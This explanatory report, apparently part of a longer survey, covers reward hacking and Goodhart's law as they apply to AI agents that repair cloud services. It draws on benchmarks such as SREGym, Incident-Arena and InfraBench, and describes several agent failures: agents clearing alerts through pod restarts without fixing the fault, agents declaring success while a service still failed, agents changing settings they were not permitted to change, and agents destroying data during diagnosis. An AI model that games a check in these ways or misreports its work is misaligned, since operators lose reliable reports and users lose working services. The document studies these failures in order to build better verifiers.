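Few faults recur purely at random. The leak in the order service recurs on an almost regular schedule, so a window on response time that ends before the tenth hour always misses it. Other faults appear only during the Monday morning rush or the end-of-month accounts, so the window has to include that event. The formula also assumes that λ is known. An engineer can estimate it from how often the fault occurred before the fix, but a single occurrence is very little evidence. Other people will also change the system over three weeks, and their changes may be part of the reason the fault hasn't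 recurred.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The calculations so far assume that the check's error rates are constant. Under Goodhart's law, they rise when someone optimises for the check. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and its goal.

In the **regressional** variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also selects for favorable noise. Suppose an agent tries ten database settings, measures response time for five minutes under each, and keeps the fastest. The winner is probably a good setting, but the load was probably also lighter than usual while it was measured. If the real differences between settings and the noise are equally large and both follow a normal distribution, the winner's real advantage over the average setting is on average half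 the measured one. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is usually mild, though, and measuring the winner again gives an unbiased estimate.

The effect stops being mild when the measurement is sometimes badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak when measurement errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Counts of logged software errors can behave this way. A good fix might cut the count by 90%, while a change that crashes the logging program cuts it by 100%, so an agent that keeps whichever change scores best will eventually keep one that crashes the logging program.

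In the **extremal** variant, which can occur without noise, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the system outside that range, where the proxy may stop tracking the goal. Among ordinary versions of the order service, slower memory growth means a smaller leak, but the version with the slowest growth may be one that rejects nearly every order.

In the **causal** variant, someone acts on the system and breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. The restart closely matches one of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases. The leak affects response time only through an intermediate step, filling the memory. A restart empties the memory, so for several hours response time carries no information about the leak. More crudely, someone can set the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the grades or an agent raises an alert's threshold.

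The **adversarial** variant involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because the British paid a bounty for dead ones. If a company credits an agent for every incident that stays closed for 30 minutes, training will favour fixes that last at least 30 minutes, with no extra reward for lasting longer. The formula for the validation window then fails because the time of recurrence now depends on the window.

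Manheim and Garrabrant classify the four variants and illustrate them with toy models, but they don't estimate how common each one is. They note that the variants often occur together. Distinguishing them still helps in choosing a remedy. For example, more data will correct for lucky noise but won't help after a restart has cut the causal link.

### Proxies that can't be gamed

It would be convenient to have a proxy that no amount of optimisation could turn against the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when one exists. They work in the setting of reinforcement learning, where training adjusts an agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation) to earn more reward. Let *J*₁(π) be the total true reward expected from policy π, and *J*₂(π) the total proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are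 two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

so that the proxy prefers the policy that is truly worse. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 points. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

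That last condition is essential. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance of cleaning each room, and training can adjust each probability separately. Training could raise the bedroom's probability by one percentage point and lower the kitchen's by two. This would raise the expected proxy reward by 0.01 and lower the expected true reward by 0.01, so the pair is hackable after all.

Skalse and his co-authors prove that this is general. Their theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and a set of available policies that contains an open set, meaning that around some policy every small adjustment of the probabilities is also available. An unhackable proxy must then either be constant over all these policies or rank them exactly as the true reward does. Expected reward is a sum over all pairs of situation and action,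 with each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy is expected to produce that pair (later occasions usually count for less). It is therefore linear in these frequencies, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement. Unless the proxy and the true reward define the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Keeping only policies that score near the top of the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

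The result is different when the agent has only a finite list of policies. In that case there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes a degenerate case.) Agents that pick from a menu of approved procedures come close to this situation, but even an unhackable proxy can fail to distinguish a mitigation from a repair. Suppose the agent can do nothing to the order service, restart it, or patch the leak and recover the lost orders. Response time an hour later ranks doing nothing last and ties the other two. This proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse option above a better one, but an agent that also saves effort would choose the restart every time.

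For an agent that writes its own commands, the theorem suggests that practically every success signal is hackable. A single reversal makes a signal hackable, however small it is and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The label is therefore less useful, since it covers good signals and bad ones alike. Skalse and his colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to measure how often agents actually game a signal.

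### Rewarding only the measurable part of a job

Economists found the same problem in setting pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured.

In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first, with some noise. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate α₁ for each unit of measured performance. The best rate is

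$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly to the worker, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how much effort on each task makes further effort on that same task more costly. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement, and both reduce the rate.

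The numerator can make the best rate lower than the value of the measured work even when the measurement has no noise, because every extra unit of that work takes effort away from the other task. If the tasks are equally valuable and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, the employer should pay only half of what the measured work is worth. If the ratio stays the same but the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best rate is zero.

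Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme version, using the example of a building contractor. If the result is worthless without the unmeasured part of the job, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the parts, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus would draw all the effort to the measured part. The proof assumes that the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't care how that work is divided.

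In repair work, clearing the alert is the measured task, while finding the leak and recovering the lost orders are unmeasured. The model predicts that a strong reward for clearing alerts will reduce investigation, even if the alerts are accurate. The analogy to AI agents is loose, though. An agent may not tire, so its tasks must compete for something other than effort, such as limited computing time. An agent also has no wage, and a fixed wage has no useful counterpart in reinforcement learning because an agent can't learn from a reward that is the same for every outcome.

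Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. This remedy transfers better to AI agents. A company could have one agent restore service and judge it by response times, and have another agent or a person look for the cause without being judged by how quickly the incident closes.

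### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

An imperfect check can still be useful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that typical outputs avoid the extremal variant of Goodhart's law and that the problem comes from optimising too hard. An agent that has not been trained on the check and gets only one or two attempts optimises only weakly for passing it.

Iyengar's formula supports this in part. He proves that false passes reduce the share of tasks solved by at most *N* times the false-pass rate. With a rate of 1% and five attempts, the loss is at most five percentage points, so an agent with few attempts solves almost as many tasks as it would if the check never passed a failure. But the bound is little help in judging how far to trust a certificate. In the example with one attempt, the imperfect check loses no real fixes, yet 24% of its certificates are false.

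A limit on retries and a better check work well together. Suppose the check in the retry example passed 1% of failures instead of 20%. If the agent had at most three attempts, 97% of certificates would be correct. With unlimited retries, the better check would still eventually certify every unfixable incident, and just under 60% of certificates would be correct.

A weaker standard than an unhackable proxy may also be enough. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. It calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, as average speed does with short commutes. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the result earns less true reward than the reference policy. For repairs, the reference policy could be the work of the on-call engineers. An agent would then be allowed some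 false passes, as long as services ended up no worse than under the engineers. To apply this standard, a company has to measure the true outcome at least some of the time, for both the engineers and the agent.

The harder problem is knowing how much optimisation has taken place. A cap of three attempts limits optimisation against the check within one incident. But if the company trains the agent on thousands of incidents, with the same check as the reward, the cap doesn't limit what the agent learns about the check's weaknesses. Optimisation can also build up without training if the company tries several agents and keeps the one with the highest rate of certified fixes.

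## Experiments on live systems: alerts that clear while the fault remains

To measure how often a check passes a failed repair, researchers need to know whether the fault is really gone. They can arrange this by breaking a system on purpose. In a live benchmark, they run a working application, such as a demonstration web shop, with simulated customers, and a program called a fault injector breaks part of it. The agent gets an operator's tools, including performance graphs, logs and a command line, and works until it declares that it has finished. The verifier then inspects the system and returns a pass or a fail.

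The benchmarks discussed here run on Kubernetes, software that starts the parts of an application on a group of machines and replaces any parts that fail. Each running copy of a part is called a pod. Kubernetes keeps a pod's settings outside the pod, so a replacement starts with the same settings, including any errors in them.

### Three verifiers and one wrong port

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name. In one of its problems, the fault injector gives a social network application's user service the wrong network port. Requests for user data fail, although the service's process can keep running.

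AIOpsLab, an earlier benchmark, passes a mitigation if the application's services are up. This kind of check could pass the port problem before the agent has done anything, because a process can be running even when nobody can reach it.

ITBench, another earlier benchmark, passes a mitigation when the alert clears. This is a better check, since failed requests can trigger an alert and correcting the port will clear it. But the alert would also clear if the agent shut down the component that sends the requests, because there would be no requests to fail.

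SREGym's verifier requires the fault to be gone and the system to be healthy. It uses evidence from the client side, such as the share of simulated users' requests that succeed, and from inside the system, such as the state of the processes and the Kubernetes cluster. Shutting down the sender would fail this check because the port would still be wrong. However, someone has to know the fault in advance and write a check for it, which is possible in a benchmark but rarely in a real outage.

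### The restart loop

Clark and colleagues write that a generic loop that restarts pods can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, because it "clears the alert without fixing the defect". An agent could then score 44% without understanding any of the faults.

Their source is *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system of four cooperating agents for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo. Running on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, Stratus solved 9 of the 18 problems. Chen and colleagues reviewed its actions and found that in eight problems it had restarted the failing pods one by one. The number is therefore right, but Chen and colleagues explain it differently. They say the restarts removed the injected faults because the injector could no longer identify the original pods.

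Normally, a restart's effect on an alert depends on where the fault is. A restart removes a stuck connection in the process's memory, but it only hides a slow fault like the order service's leak. If the fault is a wrong setting stored outside the pod, the new pod fails like the old one, and the alert stays on or soon returns. In the eight ITBench problems, the restart worked because nothing broke the pods again, a condition that exists only in a laboratory.

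On this account, the eight passes were correct, because the alerts cleared and the simulated faults were gone. A verifier that looked for the fault directly would also have passed them. The weak part was the injector. The result still counts against ITBench as a test of repair skill, since Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on persistent faults such as wrong settings and defective hardware. A better verifier alone wouldn't fix this; the benchmark needs to inject faults that survive a restart.

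The eight problems may also account for most of Stratus's own successes. Chen and colleagues report that it solved 50% of ITBench's problems, against 9.2% for the benchmark's reference agent. If all eight are among the nine it solved, it solved only one other problem, or 6% of the total. The reference agent could have restarted pods too, so the comparison isn't unfair, but it is weak evidence of which agent is better at repairing things.

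Four people are authors of both the Stratus and SREGym papers, and eight of the ten Stratus authors also worked on ITBench. Clark and colleagues may therefore know more about the eight problems than the Stratus paper explains. The overlap also means the criticism isn't independent confirmation, and the people making it were presenting a competing benchmark. The finding dates from May 2025, and ITBench's maintainers may have changed the injector since.

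### Injectors that an agent can switch off

Clark and colleagues say that the fault injectors in both AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods, so an agent could find one and disable it. They present this as a design weakness, not as behavior they observed.

In some problems, disabling the fault injector would be hard to distinguish from fixing the fault. Six of ITBench's 36 scenarios use Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms directly by killing pods, dropping network packets or slowing processors. No underlying defect causes these symptoms, so the only way to end them is to stop the tool. SREGym instead plants defects, such as wrong settings, buggy code and failing disk reads, and hides the injection machinery behind a proxy that agents can't see.

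### Keeping only the changes that improve a score

Stratus has its own verifier, which checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether components such as pods and storage volumes are healthy. Chen and colleagues describe each check as weak by itself, so Stratus stops only when all three pass.

A separate rule decides whether to keep a series of actions or undo it. The rule compares the severity of the system's state *s* before and after the actions:

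$$\mu(s)=w_1|A|+w_2|V|+w_3|L|$$

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service agreements, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are positive weights. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Stratus keeps the changes if severity is no higher afterwards, and otherwise restores the earlier state. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a bad version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so Stratus undoes the change and severity returns to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that severity, measured between one series of actions and the next, never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing is exact.

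This rule usefully limits the harm an agent can do, but only the harm that μ counts. Muting an alert could lower |*A*|, and a restart that loses 40 orders would leave μ unchanged. The rule also measures severity as soon as the last command finishes, so it can miss damage that takes ten minutes to appear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is difficult when actions affect an application's own data or outside systems.

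Undoing failed attempts made retries much more productive. On AIOpsLab's 13 mitigation problems, Stratus solved nine when it could retry up to nine times and undo each failure, three when it retried without undoing, and two with a single attempt. Retries also give wrong fixes more chances to pass, so some of that gain could have been false. Chen and colleagues examined the successful runs and concluded that Stratus had dealt with either the root cause or the condition that triggered the failure. This is some evidence that the gain was real, but they were judging their own system, and removing a trigger can leave the underlying fault in place.

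### Right fixes after wrong diagnoses

SREGym has 90 problems. In each run, the agent first submits a written diagnosis and then tries to mitigate the failure, with a limit of 30 minutes. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, running on either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and two general coding agents, Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4). They ran each combination three times per problem and repeated the experiment with "noise", brief disturbances that go away by themselves.

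| Agent and model | Mitigated | Mitigated, with noise | Mitigated after a correct diagnosis | Mitigated after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 89% | 62% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 68% | 22% |

The last two columns are for runs without noise. A correct diagnosis clearly helps, but agents also mitigated 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. These runs make up 30% of all successes for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6.

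The verifier inspected the system itself and did not rely on the diagnosis, so this figure is not a rate of false passes. Agents also kept investigating after submitting a diagnosis, and often corrected themselves when the failure persisted. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 mitigation attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In other runs, the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that worked, even though it did not understand the cause. Finding the rate of false passes would require rechecking a sample of passed runs with a stronger test.

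Some of the "wrong" diagnoses were also partly right. A language model grades each diagnosis against a description of the injected fault by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what it is, and how far its effects reach. A diagnosis needs seven points to pass, so one that names the right component and defect but earns no points on scope will fail.

Clark and colleagues compared this judge with a human expert on 100 diagnoses. The two agreed on 95%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Two other models used as judges agreed with the expert on 85% and 88%, but with each other on 97%. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. It could also mean that the two models make the same mistakes. The default judge was Sonnet 4.6, which also powered two of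 the four combinations it was grading, so diagnosis scores should be compared between models with some caution.

Noise lowered every combination's diagnosis score. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure, even when it was one of the passing disturbances. Each disturbance lasts two minutes, so an agent that acts on one will see it disappear whether or not the action had any effect. But mitigation rates barely changed for any combination except Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, one of the four tested, which often ran out of time.

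### When removing the trigger isn't enough

Most of the false passes discussed so far involve a system that looks healthy but still has a fault. In a metastable failure, a brief disturbance pushes a system into an overload that sustains itself after the disturbance ends. A verifier that checks only whether the disturbance has ended would pass a system that is still failing.

SREGym creates one in a hotel booking application. The injector configures the application's services to wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer from each other, and to retry up to 30 times. It then sends 3,000 requests per second, which the application can just about handle, and briefly overloads the processors. The failure develops as follows:

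1. The overloaded processors slow the answers to more than 50 milliseconds.
2. The waiting services give up and send their requests again.
3. The repeated requests add to the load, so answers stay slow and more requests time out.
4. The processors return to normal, but the retries are now enough to keep the application overloaded.

At worst, each original request produces 31 attempts, which turns 3,000 requests per second into 93,000. If the application can handle 5,000 per second (an invented figure), it has ample capacity for the original requests but not for the retries.

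Restarting the services clears the backlog, and every health signal may then look good. But if the retry settings stay the same, the next brief slowdown can start the overload again. Correcting the settings without a restart can leave the existing overload in place. This is a good reason to require both of SREGym's conditions and to keep watching after the system recovers. Clark and colleagues say a verifier for these failures has to keep observing to tell recovery from relapse.

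SREGym also adds a limit on processor or memory use, which makes the application vulnerable without producing any errors. According to Clark and colleagues, a fix requires removing this limit and restarting the application. Agents almost never found the limit, and none worked out how it interacted with the application's settings. Yet some runs passed after the agent corrected the settings and restarted the services. Some of these runs probably left the limit in place, in which case the verifier accepted a healthy system that still contained part of the injected fault.

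The gap between mitigation and diagnosis was also wide across the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, including hardware faults and several faults at once. Without noise, Claude Code mitigated 74.4% of these failures, but it both diagnosed and mitigated only 28.2%. About three in five of its successful mitigations therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. If SREGym's verifier has false passes, these runs are a sensible place to look for them.

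### Several faults at once

A cleared alert is harder to interpret when several faults are active, because it may be uncertain which fault triggered it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with SREGym, tests agents under these conditions. The benchmark injects about sixty faults over an hour, then continues monitoring for another thirty minutes. It calls the agent every two minutes and gives it the alert history, without saying when a fault begins. On average, about six faults are active at once.

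In the three applications tested, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault, so an agent might fix one fault while another keeps the alert active. The benchmark also removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so an alert might clear when the agent has fixed nothing, and an alert-based verifier would credit the agent with the recovery.

Tian and colleagues avoid this by counting a repair only if the agent acted on an affected service before the benchmark removed the fault. The symptom must then return to normal and stay there. If the symptom never appeared, the verifier checks that the agent corrected the faulty code or setting. The overall score is

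$$100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{a_f+a_fb_f+a_fb_fc_f}{3}$$

where 𝓕 is the set of injected faults. For each fault *f*, *a* is 1 if the agent linked it to a relevant alert, *b* is 1 if the agent found the responsible service and the faulty code or setting, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault. Otherwise they are 0. Each stage counts only if the earlier ones succeeded, so a lucky restart without a correct diagnosis earns nothing for repair. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, *d* is 1 and the whole score is halved.

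An agent that located every fault but repaired none would score 67. The best of the ten methods tested scored 41.3, and agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was active. The schedule accounts for part of the difficulty, because a fault that lasts four to twelve minutes gives the agent only about two to six turns. Tian and colleagues say they set this pace to stress agents, not to match a typical hour in production.

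Once a symptom has appeared, the repair check requires it to go away and stay away, but doesn't inspect the code or setting that caused it. An agent could correctly locate a slow leak, restart the service and get credit for a repair if the symptom didn't return before the benchmark removed the fault. Agents completed so few repairs that this can't have inflated the results by much, but it could matter more as agents improve.

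### What injected faults leave out

Injecting faults allows a repair to be checked against a known answer, but injected faults are easier to verify than many real ones. SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while large companies run thousands. SREGym's noise includes brief crashes and overloaded machines, but not the gradual exhaustion of resources that causes the order service to fail.

Lasting damage is another omission. Tian and colleagues add a fault to their catalogue only if the system recovers after they remove it. This keeps the experiment repeatable, but it makes the catalogue unlikely to include faults that permanently destroy data. Success in such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that an agent would notice lost orders.

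Reports from real operations cover some of what benchmarks leave out. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, describes several agents that companies already use. It reports that one of them, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and reduced the time needed to find root causes by 25.8%. That figure measures how quickly people reached a diagnosis, not whether the fixes lasted. The survey also cautions that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

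## Experiments on live systems: service recovery compared with lasting repair

A repair can look complete when the agent stops but fail at the next restart, for example if the agent changed a setting in the running program but not in the file the program reads when it starts. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by restarting the affected service, or repeating what had triggered the fault, after the agent finished.

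### A service check and a safety check

Incident-Arena has 20 tasks on three applications. Thirteen use a workplace messaging system that the researchers built to resemble Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses Saleor, software for running online shops. Each task has one to three planted faults, such as a database connection pool that is too small. Simulated users send requests throughout. The agent has one hour, during which it can read metrics and logs and has narrow permissions to change the system.

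When the agent declares that it has finished, or its time runs out, the verifier applies two gates:

- The outcome gate watches the service for 180 seconds under continuing traffic. It compares the rate of successful work, the response times and the error rate with limits that the researchers had measured on a healthy copy of the application.
- The safety gate restarts the service or repeats the trigger, and checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact.

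A trial passes only if both gates pass. Agents can't see the checks, and no language model helps decide the result. For every task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a scripted correct fix passes and that doing nothing fails. These tests rule out a verifier that passes an untouched broken system, as AIOpsLab's check could, but they are weaker evidence about how the gates treat partial or unusual fixes.

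Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software at every available reasoning setting, running each task three times per setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of its trials across all settings. The 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 74%, because there were only 20 tasks and they differed greatly in difficulty. The researchers calculate from the pass rates on each task that GPT-6 Astra would pass the same task three times in a row only 41% of the time.

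### How the repairs failed

Fu and colleagues sorted 1,948 failed trials by what went wrong. The classes overlap, so one trial can count in several rows.

| What went wrong | Failed trials | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A planted fault, or damage it had done, was still there | 809 | 42% |
| The change held when the agent declared success but didn't last | 782 | 40% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still out of bounds | 756 | 39% |
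| The agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit | 448 | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 | 16% |

A quick inspection would miss the 782 changes that didn't last, because they were still in place when the agent finished. A restart or the next occurrence of the trigger then undid them.

Partial repairs almost always failed too. Twelve of the tasks have more than one planted fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, the agent took some but not all of the actions in the reference solution. Agents declared 549 of these trials complete, and 15 passed. Removing one fault may improve the symptoms enough to look like success, which would explain why agents rarely noticed that work remained.

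Taking every action in the reference solution helped a great deal but didn't guarantee a pass. Agents did so in 1,638 trials and passed 966 of them (59%). Another 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some of these, a queue was still draining or a restart hadn't finished. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records, that kept the service outside its allowed limits until somebody cleared it.

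Another 329 trials failed a safety check after the full fix. In 145 of them, the agent had moved a database maintenance window to another unsafe time. In 38, it had corrected the connection pool size and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

The outcome gate may be too strict in some cases. In most of the 340 trials, the service stayed out of bounds for the whole graded period, but that period is only three minutes, and a large backlog can take longer to drain. Some of these services might have recovered later without further help. In those cases the repair would have been sound, although the agent's claim that the service had recovered would still have been premature.

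Agents can also pass without carrying out the full reference fix. On one task, 27% of trials passed, although agents carried out that fix in fewer than 3% of trials. Either the task has another valid repair, or its gates accept an invalid one.

### Knowing when to stop

Fu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is knowing when to stop. Agents typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes, so most had plenty of time left. After a full fix, agents passed 70% of the time if they made no further changes and 53% if they made more. Those that declared success within two minutes passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more.

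These numbers don't establish that stopping sooner would help. An agent that sees the service still failing will keep working, so a bad repair may cause a long delay rather than result from it. Comparing trials within the same task removes part of this problem, and the quick agents still did better on 11 of 12 tasks, by 20 points on average. But trials of the same task also differ in the model used and how well the repair had gone.

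The same difficulty affects the paper's advice to verify under load and then leave the fix alone. Agents that made nine or more read-only checks after the fix passed less often (52%) than agents that made fewer than five (63%). Agents in trouble probably check more, so this difference doesn't show that checking does harm. A proper test of the advice would randomly assign some agents to wait and recheck before they declare success.

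More reasoning didn't clearly help either. In the eight models with five comparable effort settings, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points between the lowest setting and the highest, from 39.2% to 43.8%, with an interval from −4.8 to +13.8. The mean cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Fu and colleagues write that the gain doesn't increase with the complexity of the task, but in their own figures the pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and fell by 3.1 points on tasks with one. There are too few tasks to be confident in either conclusion.

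### What a service check alone would have certified

The two gates make it possible to estimate how often a check on service indicators passes a bad repair. Fu and colleagues cross-tabulate the verdicts:

| | Safety gate passed | Safety gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gate passed | 1,139 | 990 |
| Outcome gate failed | 246 | 625 |

On these figures, a verifier that used only the outcome gate would have certified 2,129 trials, and 990 of those (47%) would have been wrongly certified by the stricter standard. Some of the 990 involved out-of-scope changes, so the fault didn't remain in all of them.

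The estimate is rough because the paper's numbers conflict. The columns in the paper's table are labelled only "Pass/Fail" and "Fail/Pass", and the caption puts the outcome gate first. That order must be right, because the reverse would leave at most 26 safety failures on the three tasks that involve the maintenance schedule, far fewer than the 145 in the text. But with that order, the table contains 246 trials that failed only the outcome gate, fewer than the 340 given in the text for the full fixes alone.

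The total number of passes is also uncertain. The results by model and by task add up to 1,139 passes, but 1,948 failures in 3,000 trials leave only 1,052. No single missing batch of trials explains the gap. The failure analysis implies about 43 fewer passes for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 than the main results do, and about 11 more for GPT-6 Sol. The best score is given as 64.3% in the abstract and as 65% in the conclusion, which attributes it to GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting, but the detailed results give 60.0% for that setting. The overall pass rate is 35% or 38% depending on the count, so the broad result holds, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

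Results for individual tasks show why both gates are needed. On one messaging task with two planted faults, all 150 trials passed the outcome gate but 135 failed the safety gate, so the service indicators couldn't separate good repairs from bad ones. On the Saleor task, the outcome gate rejected 91 trials that the safety gate would have passed, because the changes were permitted and durable but the service still didn't work properly.

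### Repairs that work but leave things behind

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, apply a similar idea to a wider range of equipment. Their 12 tasks include restoring power to a physical server, repairing a degraded storage cluster and recovering a database from its log. They gave 18 combinations of model and agent software three attempts at each task, with full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes. Then they grouped the verifier's checks by purpose:

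| Purpose of the check | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: the service works and its data are consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: the repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: no stale settings or leftover incident records remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

Gao and colleagues warn against reading the rows as stages at which some repairs drop out, because the rows cover different sets of tasks. The durability row also has only 162 results, three times the 54 attempts made at each task, so the gap between 91.5% and 80.9% could partly reflect which tasks happened to include a durability check.

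The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. On a task about a scheduler for computing clusters, agents passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks for leftover packages and outdated limits. They passed 1 of 54 on the other task, which recreates a real incident at a university computing centre that uses Pelican, a system for sharing scientific data. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity no longer matched the one in a central registry, and users couldn't fetch data. A complete repair has to reconcile the two identities, restore the services that depend on them, and remove a marker indicating that an incident is open.

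Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without checking the keys it summarised, so the original fault remained. Others fixed the identity but made a neighbouring server unreachable. In the strongest attempts, agents restored the data flow and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left the incident marker in place.

A stale marker is much less serious than a live fault, since users can fetch their data again. The agents also couldn't see the verifier's checks, so they may have missed some of the cleanup because nobody had told them to do it. The 38.9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents leave something harmful behind.

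Other leftovers in InfraBench are more serious. In the storage task, an agent can restore the cluster's visible health while a hidden setting on one device still limits the speed of data recovery. Across the benchmark, 15 of the 18 combinations left hidden configuration entries of this kind in at least one attempt.

Agents sometimes caused damage while diagnosing the problem. In the database task, the missing records survive only in a write-ahead log, a file where the database writes changes before applying them. Opening the database to inspect it can trigger a routine cleanup that discards the log's contents. Agents built on 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once, and a health check could easily miss the loss.

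Scores that give partial credit can hide how often a job is incomplete. Claude Fable 5, the top model, averaged 89.2% but completed only 28 of 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly.

### How human administrators compare

Low pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether a competent person would do better. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison for databases. Its 106 scenarios run on PostgreSQL databases with active workloads and persistent data. A run earns a "Safe Pass" if the agent respects the safety constraints and either the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone.

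Human database administrators achieved a Safe Pass in 99 of 106 scenarios (93.4%), and the best automated system did so in 19 (17.9%). The human result indicates that the scenarios are solvable and that the safety constraints don't rule out ordinary good practice.

Agents diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7% of the 848 automated runs, reached the required outcome in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%. More than a third of the successful outcomes therefore broke a safety constraint, and a verifier that measured only recovery would have accepted them. The share of runs that reached the outcome safely fell from 19.6% on easy scenarios to 7.6% on hard ones. The July 2026 study includes database agents built on GPT-5.5, so newer models such as GPT-6 may have narrowed the gap with people.

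### The right diagnosis and the wrong action

In the SREGym experiments, agents often restored service after a wrong diagnosis. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch, a correct diagnosis without a valid recovery plan, using a benchmark called R2Act. They injected faults into Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, and recorded the logs, metrics and system state for 302 incidents. A model reads one of these records, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes a recovery action and its target. The plan is valid if it matches one the researchers listed for that incident.

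The strongest setups gave the model retrieved examples along with the record. Five models tested this way named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. But even when they had both the service and the fault type right, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were invalid. Without the retrieved examples, 59.1% to 75.3% were invalid. In a typical error, the model correctly identifies that the shopping cart is affected by a fault in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. It then restarts the cart service, which leaves the faulty DNS rule in place.

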